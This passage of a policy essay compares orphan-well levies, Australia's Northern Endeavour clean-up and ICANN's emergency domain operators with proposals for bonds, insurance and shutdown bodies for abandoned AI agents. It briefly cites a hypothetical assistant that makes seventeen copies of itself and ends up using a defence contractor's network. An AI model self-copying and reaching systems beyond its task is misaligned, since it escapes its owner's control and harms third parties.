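The companies that fund the association also largely control it. Oil and gas lobbying organisations appoint five of its six board members, according to *The Orphan Well Association Annual Report 2025/2026* (Yewchuk, 2026). ABlawg (2024), a University of Calgary law blog, reported that the regulator had also let the association control the appointment of insolvency trustees. The blog argued that this obstructs the handling of failed companies because the board has an economic interest in the outcome. Presumably the industry would rather keep wells off the orphan list, since its levy pays for those on it.

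### A levy that follows the backlog

The regulator sets the levy each year after consulting the Orphan Well Association and industry groups. The association says the amount depends on the closure work expected in the coming year. The levy therefore pays for work left by companies that have already failed and doesn't build up a reserve for future failures.

The levy was C$144 million in 2025/26 and is C$155 million in 2026/27. With the 2025/26 money, the association plugged 721 wells and obtained certificates that 850 sites had been restored. On average, plugging a well costs C$28,800 and restoring a site costs C$27,000, though some cost far more. In the town of Bonnyville, a well from the 1950s was leaking methane into a home, and the association had to buy and demolish two houses and a duplex to reach the well.

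In March 2026 the association had 4,200 wells to plug. Long Run's wells brought the total to about 7,400. At last year's rate, plugging them all would take ten years, including four for Long Run's, even if no other company failed. The estimated cost of closing everything rose from C$1.16 billion to C$1.66 billion, or nearly eleven years of the current levy. In 2021 the estimate was no more than C$700 million.

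The association also owes C$330 million to the provincial and federal governments. The Narwhal describes the association's public loans as interest-free, so taxpayers are subsidising a system meant to spare them the cost. The repayments run until 2035, with the largest due in the final few years, and will leave less of the levy for closing wells.

The association compares its backlog to "a 30-year mortgage" that it is steadily paying off. Yewchuk replies that the amount owed has more than doubled since 2021 and that at least another C$350 million in closure costs will probably be added soon. The regulator and the association expect to raise the levy by 7% a year, which would double it to more than C$300 million by about 2037 and might clear the backlog around 2038. Yewchuk doubts the regulator will keep raising it or that Alberta's ageing producers will be able to pay.

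Yewchuk thinks the fund should work like insurance and collect money before companies fail. Making up for past undercharging in a single year would take a levy of about C$1.7 billion. As with Diversified Energy, a bill that large could bankrupt the weaker companies, so the levy should have been higher when the industry was healthier. The regulator has calculated how long different levies would take to clear the backlog, but it refused to give Yewchuk the figures.

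### The *Northern Endeavour*

The *Northern Endeavour*, a 274-metre vessel moored about 550 km northwest of Darwin, processed and stored oil from seabed wells. NOGA, a small company, bought the ageing oil fields from Woodside and Talisman in 2016, according to Offshore Engineer's *Gov't Stuns Oil Firms with Levy to Decommission Abandoned Timor Sea Field*. The vessel was corroding, and the offshore regulator worried that NOGA couldn't pay for an oil spill. Production stopped in 2019, and the owners went into liquidation in February 2020.

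The Australian government has been responsible for the vessel and the oil fields ever since (Greenaway and Beresford, 2021, *Introduction of a temporary levy on offshore petroleum production*). It took ownership of the vessel and had to arrange maintenance, insurance and contractors for a kind of project it had never run before.

The vessel is now at a recycling yard, but nine wells still need to be permanently plugged. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About the Northern Endeavour* says the contractor for the wells must first finish the engineering design and get regulatory approval. The government is still choosing a company to remove the seabed equipment.

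The replacement operator, Petrofac, also ran into trouble. The government had hired it to remove the *Northern Endeavour*, but its parent company went into administration in October 2025. Energy News Bulletin reported in January 2026 that Petrofac was changing owners.

Boiling Cold's *Oil and gas producers to start paying up to $1B* put the expected cost of the whole clean-up at up to A$1 billion. To recover it, the government charges offshore producers A$0.48 for every barrel of oil, or the equivalent amount of gas. The levy applies from July 2021, but Parliament didn't pass the law until 2022, so the government had to pay the early bills itself.

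The levy raised A$1.155 billion in its first three years, according to figures in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Offshore petroleum cost recovery levy*. That is already more than the estimate, though the government may have spent a different amount. The levy covers years of upkeep as well as removal, so every delay raises the cost. It must end by June 2030, and the minister can end it sooner if the government has recovered its costs.

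The head of the industry's trade association called the levy "a terrible precedent". The complaint is reasonable, because a company that never owned any part of the field pays the same rate per barrel as one that sold it to NOGA. Australia has since strengthened its trailing liability rules so that the government can order former owners to clean up. But the new powers apply only to companies that gave up their interests from 2021 onwards, so they don't cover Woodside and Talisman, which sold in 2016.

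The liquidators of the vessel's former owners are also suing the government for more than A$1 billion over the collapse, Energy News Bulletin reported in December 2025. A government that steps in may therefore have to defend its decisions in court as well as do the work.

### ICANN's emergency operators

Every internet address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .wed. A company called a registry keeps the master list of names under that ending and often hires a "back-end" provider to run the servers. If both stop working, the websites and email addresses under that ending stop too.

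When ICANN opened applications for hundreds of new domains in 2012, it planned for some registries to fail. It required three safeguards:

- Data escrow. The registry regularly deposits a copy of its registration data with an independent company, so a successor knows who owns each name.
- A Continued Operations Instrument. This was a letter of credit or cash deposit that would pay for the domain's critical functions for up to three years after a failure. Registries had to keep it only for the first six years of their contracts.
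- Emergency operators. ICANN signs contracts in advance with organisations that can run a failed domain. Since 2019 these have been Nominet in Britain, CNNIC in China and CIRA in Canada, which already run their countries' own domains and so have the staff and equipment.

ICANN can call in an emergency operator if any of five critical functions is down for too long. ICANN (2017) lists them as answering address lookups, registering names, running Whois (the public directory of name owners), depositing the escrow data, and maintaining the digital signatures that protect lookups from forgery. The limit for Whois is 24 hours of downtime in a week.

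These triggers are much easier to apply than a solvency test. ICANN can tell from its own monitoring when a function is down, so it doesn't need to see the registry's accounts or wait for a court.

### The takeover of .wed

The first registry to need this was Atgron, a small American company that ran .wed for couples getting married. A name cost about $50 a year for the first two years, then $30,000 to renew, to encourage couples to give up their names to others. Only one company agreed to sell the names, and by late 2017 there were about 40 names.

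Atgron's contract with its back-end provider, CoCCA, expired at the end of November 2017. CoCCA had told ICANN in advance when it expected to stop, but the rules required a critical function to fail before ICANN could appoint an emergency operator. According to several people involved, somebody deliberately switched off Whois to meet this requirement, Murphy (2017) reports in *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?* This did less harm than letting the websites go down. ICANN appointed Nominet on 8 December.

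The emergency operator kept existing domain names working, but nobody could renew them. ICANN and Atgron then went through mediation and arbitration, and the arbitrator found that Atgron owed ICANN fees. ICANN didn't terminate the contract until October 2020.

ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) set out a plan to sell .wed to a new registry by the end of that year. ICANN would deduct its costs and any unpaid fees from the price and give the rest to Atgron. Domain Incite's *ICANN to auction off first failed new gTLD* (2021) pointed out that Atgron might make more money from the sale than it ever had from selling names. But IANA's *Delegation Record for .WED*, part of the official register of top-level domains, still listed Nominet's emergency servers in January 2025, although the financial instrument was meant to cover three years at most.

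### Later takeovers

The second failure was .desi, a domain for people from the Indian subcontinent and their descendants elsewhere. Its registry gave up in July 2023, and Nominet took over in October, when the domain had 1,743 names. The third, in July 2024, was .nowruz, named after the Persian new year. It had barely a dozen names, and its registry had lost its back-end provider earlier that year.

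About a week later, ICANN gave Nominet four more domains from the same registry, according to Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*. None had ever launched, and ICANN had at first said they didn't need an emergency operator.

The handover of .nowruz was the first to keep the domain's digital signatures intact, which Nominet credits to close cooperation with ICANN and the outgoing provider. A new operator can find out which names exist from the escrowed data, but it needs help from whoever was running the servers to transfer the signatures smoothly. If that back-end provider has also gone bankrupt, it may have nobody left who can help.

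Money was probably harder to find for these domains than for .wed. Both registries had to keep their financial instruments for six years and failed well after that, so ICANN may have had nothing to draw on.

ICANN also doesn't have to act when a domain exceeds the limit. The Russian registry behind .gdn exceeded the Whois limit in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and again in 2022, when it had around 11,000 names. The registry's 24-hour emergency contact couldn't help when ICANN called, but ICANN still gave the registry more time to fix the problem, perhaps because taking over a domain with thousands of names is more disruptive than taking over one with 40.

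### The contract for the 2026 domains

ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026), which the board approved in March for the new round of domains, now lets a registry ask for an emergency operator before anything breaks. This fixes the problem that led to the Whois shutdown. ICANN had also considered a broader power to transfer a domain before any function fails, but its *Proposed Next Round Base gTLD Registry Agreement* (2025) shows that it dropped the idea.

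The contract still requires data escrow, which must start within 14 days of the domain going live. It also requires a failed registry to hand over any other data the emergency operator needs. ICANN can end the contract if the registry files for bankruptcy or dissolves. In the United States, though, bankruptcy law generally prevents a company from ending a contract just because the other side has filed.

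The biggest change came in 2026, when ICANN stopped requiring a Continued Operations Instrument from any new registry. In 2023, its board had refused to exempt even companies that run a domain only for their own brand, because "there would be no fund to draw from" if one failed.

A registry that recovers and wants its domain back must repay the emergency operator's costs. A bankrupt registry probably never will, which leaves ICANN to pay. ICANN may be able to afford this, since the domains taken over so far have been tiny and the emergency operators already have the necessary systems, but it might not be able to afford several large failures at once. ICANN still checks applicants' finances at the start, though a check in 2026 is little help in predicting a failure in 2035.

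### Keeping a service alive or ending it

ICANN's choice between rescuing a domain and ending it depends mostly on whether outsiders use it. When a company gives up a domain that only it used, ICANN removes the domain from the internet's central directory. It had done this about a dozen times by 2020. The new contract extends the approach to emergencies, so ICANN can temporarily remove a failed domain that has no outside users instead of paying someone to run it. That would have worked for the four unlaunched domains from 2024.

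When a domain has users, the emergency operator keeps existing names working but adds no new ones. This protects customers while ICANN looks for a buyer, but the arrangement needs a deadline. In 2021, .wed had 39 names left, and only 32 appeared to belong to real customers. A year's notice and some help moving to another domain would probably have served them as well as keeping .wed running indefinitely.

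It is usually clear what will happen to a failed firm's wells. A receiver may sell the good ones, and the association's job is to close the rest. Landowners don't lose a service when it plugs an old well. The *Northern Endeavour* needed both upkeep and removal, because the government had to keep the corroding vessel safe for years before it could remove it. The upkeep was expensive enough to create pressure to finish. By contrast, keeping 39 wedding domain names online costs so little that nobody has had much reason to stop.

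## Which of these designs could transfer to AI agents?

The designs that would transfer best to AI agents are an operator of last resort and small guarantees that depend on what an agent has permission to do. Self-bonding and flat bonds would probably fail for the same reasons they failed in coal and oil, and a fund that grows over decades is too slow for companies that may last three years. Hosts and model providers are usually still solvent when an operator fails. The law could reasonably require them to stop an agent on request, but not to pay for everything it did.

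For most agents, a full system of registration, guarantees and a shutdown body would probably cost more than it saved. It makes more sense for agents that could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

### How agents differ from wells and mines

A well stays in one place, so an inspector can find it even if the paperwork is lost. An agent can move to another server in minutes or have many copies running at once. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet. The copies consult other companies' agents, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist by then, and it isn't clear how many there were. AI Frontiers, an AI policy publication, points out that an identity system would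 have to work both for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for those that exist for 20 years.

For AI agents, starting a shutdown quickly is more useful than having a large shutdown fund, because stopping an agent is usually cheap and waiting can be expensive. An orphaned well, by contrast, costs about $67,000 to plug, and a month's delay often makes little difference. Suppose the restaurant-ordering agent wastes $50 a night at each of its 40 restaurants. In two nights they would lose $4,000, more than the $3,000 a contractor might charge to find and stop the agent.

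Shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the agent, which is rarely true of plugging a dry well. Whoever stops an agent needs to know who its customers are and how much warning they need.

On the other hand, an agent on a rented server has a host and usually a model provider, both of which were selling it services until recently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. A regulator could therefore reach most agents through a few large companies, though a fault in one provider's model could affect thousands of operators at once.

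Finally, there is little loss history for setting prices, and any history goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, data from two years ago comes from agents that could only complete tasks about one sixty-fourth as long as agents can now.

### Bonds for agents

The table gives a verdict on each design, based on what made it work or fail in other industries.

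| Design | What made it work or fail | Do agents meet the condition? | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bond | Failed when one fixed sum covered any number of wells | No, because copies cost almost nothing | As a minimum only |
| Bond scaled to risk | Works if the regulator spots a growing risk while the company can still pay | Partly; permissions are easier to check than finances | Yes, for powerful agents |
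| Self-bonding | Failed because the guarantee was worth little once the company was insolvent | No | No |
| Surety bond | Works if the surety can judge the risk and stays solvent | Mostly, for shutdown costs | Yes |
| Segregated fund | Worked when most of the money arrived decades early | No, because many operators will fail young | Only if the operator pays in full at the start |
| Pooled levy | Works if it starts before a backlog forms and failures come gradually | Unclear; an AI downturn could cause many failures at once | To supplement bonds |
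| Trailing liability | Works if a solvent seller can choose a responsible buyer | Yes for sellers of agents, no for hosts | For sales |
| Operator of last resort | Works with a clear trigger, deposited data and money | Yes, if operators deposit the data | Yes |

Flat bonds on federal land let companies cover hundreds of wells for the price of a few. An AI operator could add a hundred copies of an agent in an afternoon, so a flat bond would become inadequate faster. Requiring a bond for each agent isn't a good solution either, because the operator and the regulator may disagree about what counts as one agent.

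A regulator could instead look at what the agents have permission to do. A simple measure for agents that spend money is

exposure = N × s × t

where N is the number of accounts the agent can use, s is the most it can spend through each account in a day, and t is the number of days its credentials last if nobody renews them. If the ordering agent has 40 tokens that last seven days, each with a $500 daily limit, its exposure is $140,000. With 24-hour tokens it is $20,000. Extra copies don't change the figure if they share the same tokens and limits.

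The regulator could set a smaller bond for companies with less exposure, which would give them a reason to use tokens that expire sooner. This measure of exposure doesn't cover agents that handle private data or control machines, so those would need separate rules. But it has an advantage over Queensland's scheme for mines, which depends on an official noticing that a company's finances are getting worse. An AI company could go from well funded to insolvent between annual reviews, but its agents' permissions stay the same until somebody changes them.

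Self-bonding would be even riskier for AI companies than it was for coal. The three coal companies that went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 could replace their self-bonds because they still had mines worth running. A failed software company may have nothing comparable. Large, healthy companies will say they don't need an outside guarantee, but a small bond should be cheap for them.

Surety bonds look more promising, despite the lack of loss history. A surety that guarantees a shutdown can't lose more than the value of the bond. It mainly has to judge whether the company will fail before completing the shutdown, a fairly ordinary job, and doesn't have to predict everything an agent might do wrong. Sureties already make that kind of judgement about builders and miners. A start-up with one year of accounts might still have to put up the full value of the bond as collateral. The regulator should limit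 how much of the market one surety can cover, since West Virginia became afraid to claim on its largest surety's bonds.

### Funds and levies

An AI company might fail before its third annual payment into a trust, whereas a nuclear trust can grow for forty years. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* suggests another way to collect money early, an "environmental earnout" that would hold back part of a project's profits until the company has restored the land. But many AI companies have no profits. Character.AI was losing money every month, so an earnout would have raised nothing, while 1% of its revenue would have raised about $53,000 a month. It would be simpler for a small operator to give an outside trustee the whole sum before the agent starts work.

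A levy could pay for shutting down unlisted agents. It would probably be easiest to collect through the bills that model providers and hosts send to operators. If 100,000 operators each paid $20 a year, the levy would raise $2 million, enough for 40 shutdowns at $50,000 each. But if an AI downturn left 400 operators' agents running, the fund would need $20 million just as fewer companies were paying the levy.

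Trout expects national compensation funds, such as the American one for oil spills, to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, with companies taking less care because someone else will pay. Trout considers these funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes no-fault compensation for people harmed by AI agents. Such a scheme could pay the restaurants quickly without a lawsuit, but someone else would have to stop the agent.

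### Should hosts and model providers pay?

Hosts and model providers have money, earn income from the agent and can cut off something it needs. Shavell's argument for extending liability to solvent parties with some control over a risk seems to apply well to them. If a host had to pay for the damage its customers' orphaned agents caused, it would probably check sooner on customers who stop responding.

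But hosts and model providers didn't choose the agent's task. An oil company that sells a well knows what it is selling and can pick the buyer, whereas the ordering agent's host only rented out a small server. If hosts and model providers had to pay for spoiled food, they might inspect customers' data more closely, demand deposits from small companies or turn them away. They also might not be very good at identifying which customers are risky.

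I find this objection convincing on paying for damage but much weaker on stopping the agent, because a host can suspend a server without understanding the agent's task. A law could give hosts and model providers 24 hours to suspend an account after a verified order from a court or regulator, and make them liable for later harm if they ignored it. It should also protect them from lawsuits for obeying the order.

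The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group concerned with extreme risks, would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophes without proof of fault. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release. This resembles trailing liability because the developer would remain liable for copies it no longer controls.

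The bill exempts hosts and the companies that deploy agents. It would make developers more careful about releasing dangerous models, but it wouldn't help the restaurants, whose losses are thousands of times too small to qualify. It also might not cover an orphaned agent still running on an open-weight model six years after its release.

Ordinary trailing liability would work better when one operator sells its agents to another. The seller could remain responsible until the buyer had registered the agents and posted its own guarantee. This would make it harder for a company to move its old agents into a shell company and let the shell fail.

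### What an operator of last resort could do

ICANN's emergency operators can take over almost any internet domain because every domain needs the same few functions. AI agents do much more varied work. One organisation couldn't competently run a restaurant's purchasing, an employer's hiring and a hospital's medicine orders, so a shutdown body for agents should generally suspend them rather than keep them running. It would warn customers, preserve records and close each case by a fixed deadline, so that no agent lingered for years as .wed did.

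A similar association for AI agents would need far less equipment than Alberta's Orphan Well Association, because the companies hosting the agents would do most of the physical work. It would find it harder to learn quickly that an operator had failed. It could watch for missed credential renewals and official insolvency notices, neither of which would require access to every company's accounts.

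### Insurers are starting to exclude AI

A shutdown guarantee won't compensate victims, so many proposals also rely on liability insurance. This insurance may be harder to get than it was a year ago. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses because they didn't exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI.

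*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of the AI exclusion. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, from a general liability policy. Another removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

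More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report also cites news reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests, though approval doesn't mean that every policy now has an exclusion. Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty" from such exclusions.

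The restaurants might be little worse off, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage, and most of the restaurants' losses are wasted money. But patients harmed by an agent that adjusts medicine doses could be much worse off if its operator had no other cover.

Specialist insurers sell AI cover, with limits that CSIS puts at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is too little for the largest AI companies but would be plenty for a company of twelve people. Its more likely problems would be the price and whether the policy would still pay out after the company stopped paying premiums.

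CSIS also reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers commonly use to decide whether a risk is insurable. Nobody can predict the largest possible loss or how often losses will happen, and insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. A shutdown bond has a fixed limit, which largely avoids the problem of predicting the largest loss, and a register of agents would help give insurers the information they lack about their customers.

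Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. Insurers could test agents directly instead of waiting for accidents, much as cyber insurers test a company's defences. Several of the authors work for insurers or brokers that would benefit from this market. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes a related approach and estimates losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and its customers' exposure.

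These tests would need to cover how an agent performs after employees leave. An agent that performs well while an employee corrects it every morning might do much worse without those corrections. Insurers may also exclude the largest losses. Trout and colleagues themselves advise excluding losses caused by a model provider's failure for now, because one failure could produce claims from thousands of customers.

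### When does insurance make companies safer?

In a December 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurance reduces accidents instead of just paying for them. Insurance makes the public safer only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that comes with being covered.

Companies that take too little care to begin with have the most room for improvement. A company might do so because it is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it would owe), racing competitors, or run by overconfident founders. Trout finds all three pressures among leading AI developers. But an insurer needs good reasons to address them.

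Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether insurance reduces harm. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while insurance against catastrophic spills and leaks seems to have made them more careful. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and uses the results to set premiums. In other cases, insurers have reduced their customers' legal liability rather than harm, by helping them hide damaging information or by teaching employers how to avoid lawsuits without treating workers any better.

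Trout compares two ways of making AI companies buy insurance, and expects the first, a broad mandate, to do little good. It would cover many developers and deployers for many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million and many exclusions. Insurers would compete for customers and work out the right price only after accidents happened. The largest companies would insure themselves through captive insurers.

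Trout prefers the narrow mandate for leading developers, which would cover only specified catastrophes, with limits of at least $2 billion. Insurers would probably refuse to offer that much, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly. Either way, one specialist insurer would have a lot of money at stake and only a few companies to watch.

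Inspections by insurers wouldn't work for small operators, because an insurer won't send an engineer to a company that pays it $2,000 a year. Trout also points out that deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays, have no effect once the customer has been liquidated. And an insurer can't charge a dissolved company a higher premium the next year.

Texas's bonding rule succeeded, which is a reason not to dismiss broad mandates altogether. But the drillers there all did similar work, and sureties and insurers could look at their safety records. Insurers would need comparable information about AI agents before a mandate for them could work as well as Texas's.

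### Proposals for deposits and registers

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that an agent's provider make a specific promise, and deposit money to back it, before anyone uses the agent. For example, the provider of an email assistant could promise that the assistant will write only to people on an approved list. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts up a small bond. A verifier checks the agent's recorded actions, and an escrow pays valid claims from the deposit, so the guarantee doesn't depend on an insurer's judgement.

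The deposit would still be there if the provider went bankrupt, unless earlier claims had used it up. But in this design the provider sends the record to the verifier, so a version for failed companies would need somebody else to keep and send the record. The deposit also pays only for broken promises, so stopping the agent would need separate funding.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes first making an agent's creator or operator liable, then moving gradually to compulsory insurance and cryptocurrency deposits. For orphaned agents, the deposit should come first, because the operator's liability is worth least when the operator has failed.

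Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run but identifiable people would own. An agent could make a contract or spend money for the A-corp only by presenting its digital certificate. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough. An A-corp would solve part of the problem of counting agents, because a court could deal with the certificate and the A-corp's assets without deciding how many agents were using them. Its owners could still die or lose interest, so someone would have to check on them occasionally.

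The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, is narrower. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the bill would let people choose agents to act for them on large online platforms, under rules written by the Federal Trade Commission. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), says it focuses on online shopping and similar consumer uses. It therefore probably wouldn't apply to an agent that orders food for restaurants.

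### A combined arrangement

Suppose a government wanted to combine the more promising ideas. It could apply them to agents that spend money, change other companies' records or control equipment without a person approving each action. The arrangement would have five parts:

1. Registration. The operator names a responsible company and a contact person, and lists the hosts, model accounts and outside services it uses. It registers each deployment, however many copies are running.
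2. Expiring credentials. To renew them, the contact person has to approve and the company must still be on the official register and not in liquidation.
3. Deposited shutdown records. An independent firm holds up-to-date instructions, a list of customers to warn, and a key that can pause the server but can't read its data or give the agent new tasks.
4. A modest guarantee. A bond or deposit covers the expected cost of hiring an outsider to do the shutdown. A small levy pays for overruns and unlisted agents.
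5. A named body. It receives missed renewals and insolvency notices, checks them, and can order hosts and model providers to suspend an agent.

The records would make the guarantee cheaper. If they cut the cost of shutting down the ordering agent from $50,000 to $15,000, a surety's 4% annual fee would fall from $2,000 to $600.

Suppose the ordering company runs out of money on a Monday and its staff leave. Its tokens expire on Saturday morning, and the contact person is supposed to renew them by Thursday. When nobody does, the body warns the 40 restaurants. On Friday it learns that a court has appointed a liquidator, and it has the server paused that afternoon. By then the agent has placed 160 orders since the failure. It would have placed 1,200 if it had kept running through a 30-day grace period for unpaid bills.

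If the body had done nothing, the tokens would have expired after 200 orders. So in this case the agents stop mainly because their credentials expire. The body is more useful for warning customers, sorting out unfinished orders, and stopping agents whose credentials last longer than they should.

### How the arrangement could fail

The most obvious weakness is that some agents won't be registered. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers refusing service to unregistered agents and making them post capital before they can register. Pearson acknowledges that agents could use stolen credentials, privately owned computers or hosts that ignore the rules, so the system would mainly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. This weakness matters less for agents left running after ordinary bankruptcies, since a company that orders food for restaurants has little reason to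 hide its agent while it is in business.

Foreign agents are harder to regulate because a government can give orders to hosts and model providers within its jurisdiction, but not to a foreign host running an open-weight model. It could tell domestic businesses to refuse unregistered agents, or make them liable for dealing with one, as Pearson suggests, but those businesses would then have to check who or what was placing each order. Pearson also warns that very high capital requirements would push activity into less regulated places, which is another reason to keep the guarantee small.

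Operators may also file false or incomplete lists. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now use agents without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge, so even an honest director could sign an inaccurate inventory. Hosts could help by sending the register a list of each company's active accounts. The body could also test a few companies each year by asking a contractor to pause their agents using only the deposited records. If the contractor failed, the company would have to fix the records or post a larger guarantee.

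For small companies, the paperwork might cost more than the bond. Suppose the ordering company spends 40 hours a year on it at $60 an hour. With the $600 surety fee, the total is $3,000 a year. Suppose also that the company has a 20% chance of failing this year, and that one failure in ten leaves the agent running long enough to do $60,000 of damage. The expected damage is only $1,200, so the arrangement isn't worthwhile even if it prevents all the damage. With the same probabilities, it would pay for itself only if the agent could do at least $150,000 of damage.

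These figures are invented, but they suggest that a government should exempt many agents. Otherwise it could impose a large cost on useful small companies and give bigger competitors an advantage.

The power to shut down agents could be dangerous. A competitor might send a false insolvency notice, or officials might use the power against a company they disliked. If 100,000 operators each had a 1% chance of accidentally missing a renewal in a given year, the body would receive about 1,000 false alarms. If only 100 agents were orphaned that year, false alarms would outnumber them ten to one.

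A missed renewal should therefore lead to a phone call before anyone pauses the agent, except in an emergency. The body should need independent evidence that the operator has failed, and the operator should be able to appeal to a court within days. Pausing an agent should leave its data intact. Hackers would also be tempted to attack the firm that holds the keys, because they could use the keys to stop thousands of businesses at once. Requiring the host to approve each pause separately would reduce this risk but would add some delay.

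### The case for relying on unpaid bills

A government could reasonably decide to adopt none of these designs. Most agents left without an operator will stop when the operator's payment card is declined, and there is no well-documented case of one causing serious harm after its operator went bankrupt or dissolved. Agents might also change completely within three years, leaving companies to keep records that were designed for older software.

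Waiting to act until many companies are close to failure, as some oil and coal regulators did, would be a mistake. But a bad agent is usually much easier to stop than a leaking well, so governments don't have to prepare for every small operator in the same way.

A sensible first step would be to make expiring credentials the default and give hosts a clear duty to suspend agents on a verified order. Neither requires a new fund. Regulators could then ask for guarantees from operators whose agents handle large payments, medicines or industrial equipment, because those agents could do serious damage if left unattended for a few days.

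An AI incident database could also help show how common orphaned agents are. CSIS and Trout and colleagues both want one at NIST, the US standards agency. If it relied on operators' reports, it would miss many orphaned agents, because the companies that should have reported them would be gone. Liquidators and hosts would have to report them instead. A liquidator could add a question to the usual paperwork about whether any of the company's agents were still running and, if so, who had been paying for them.
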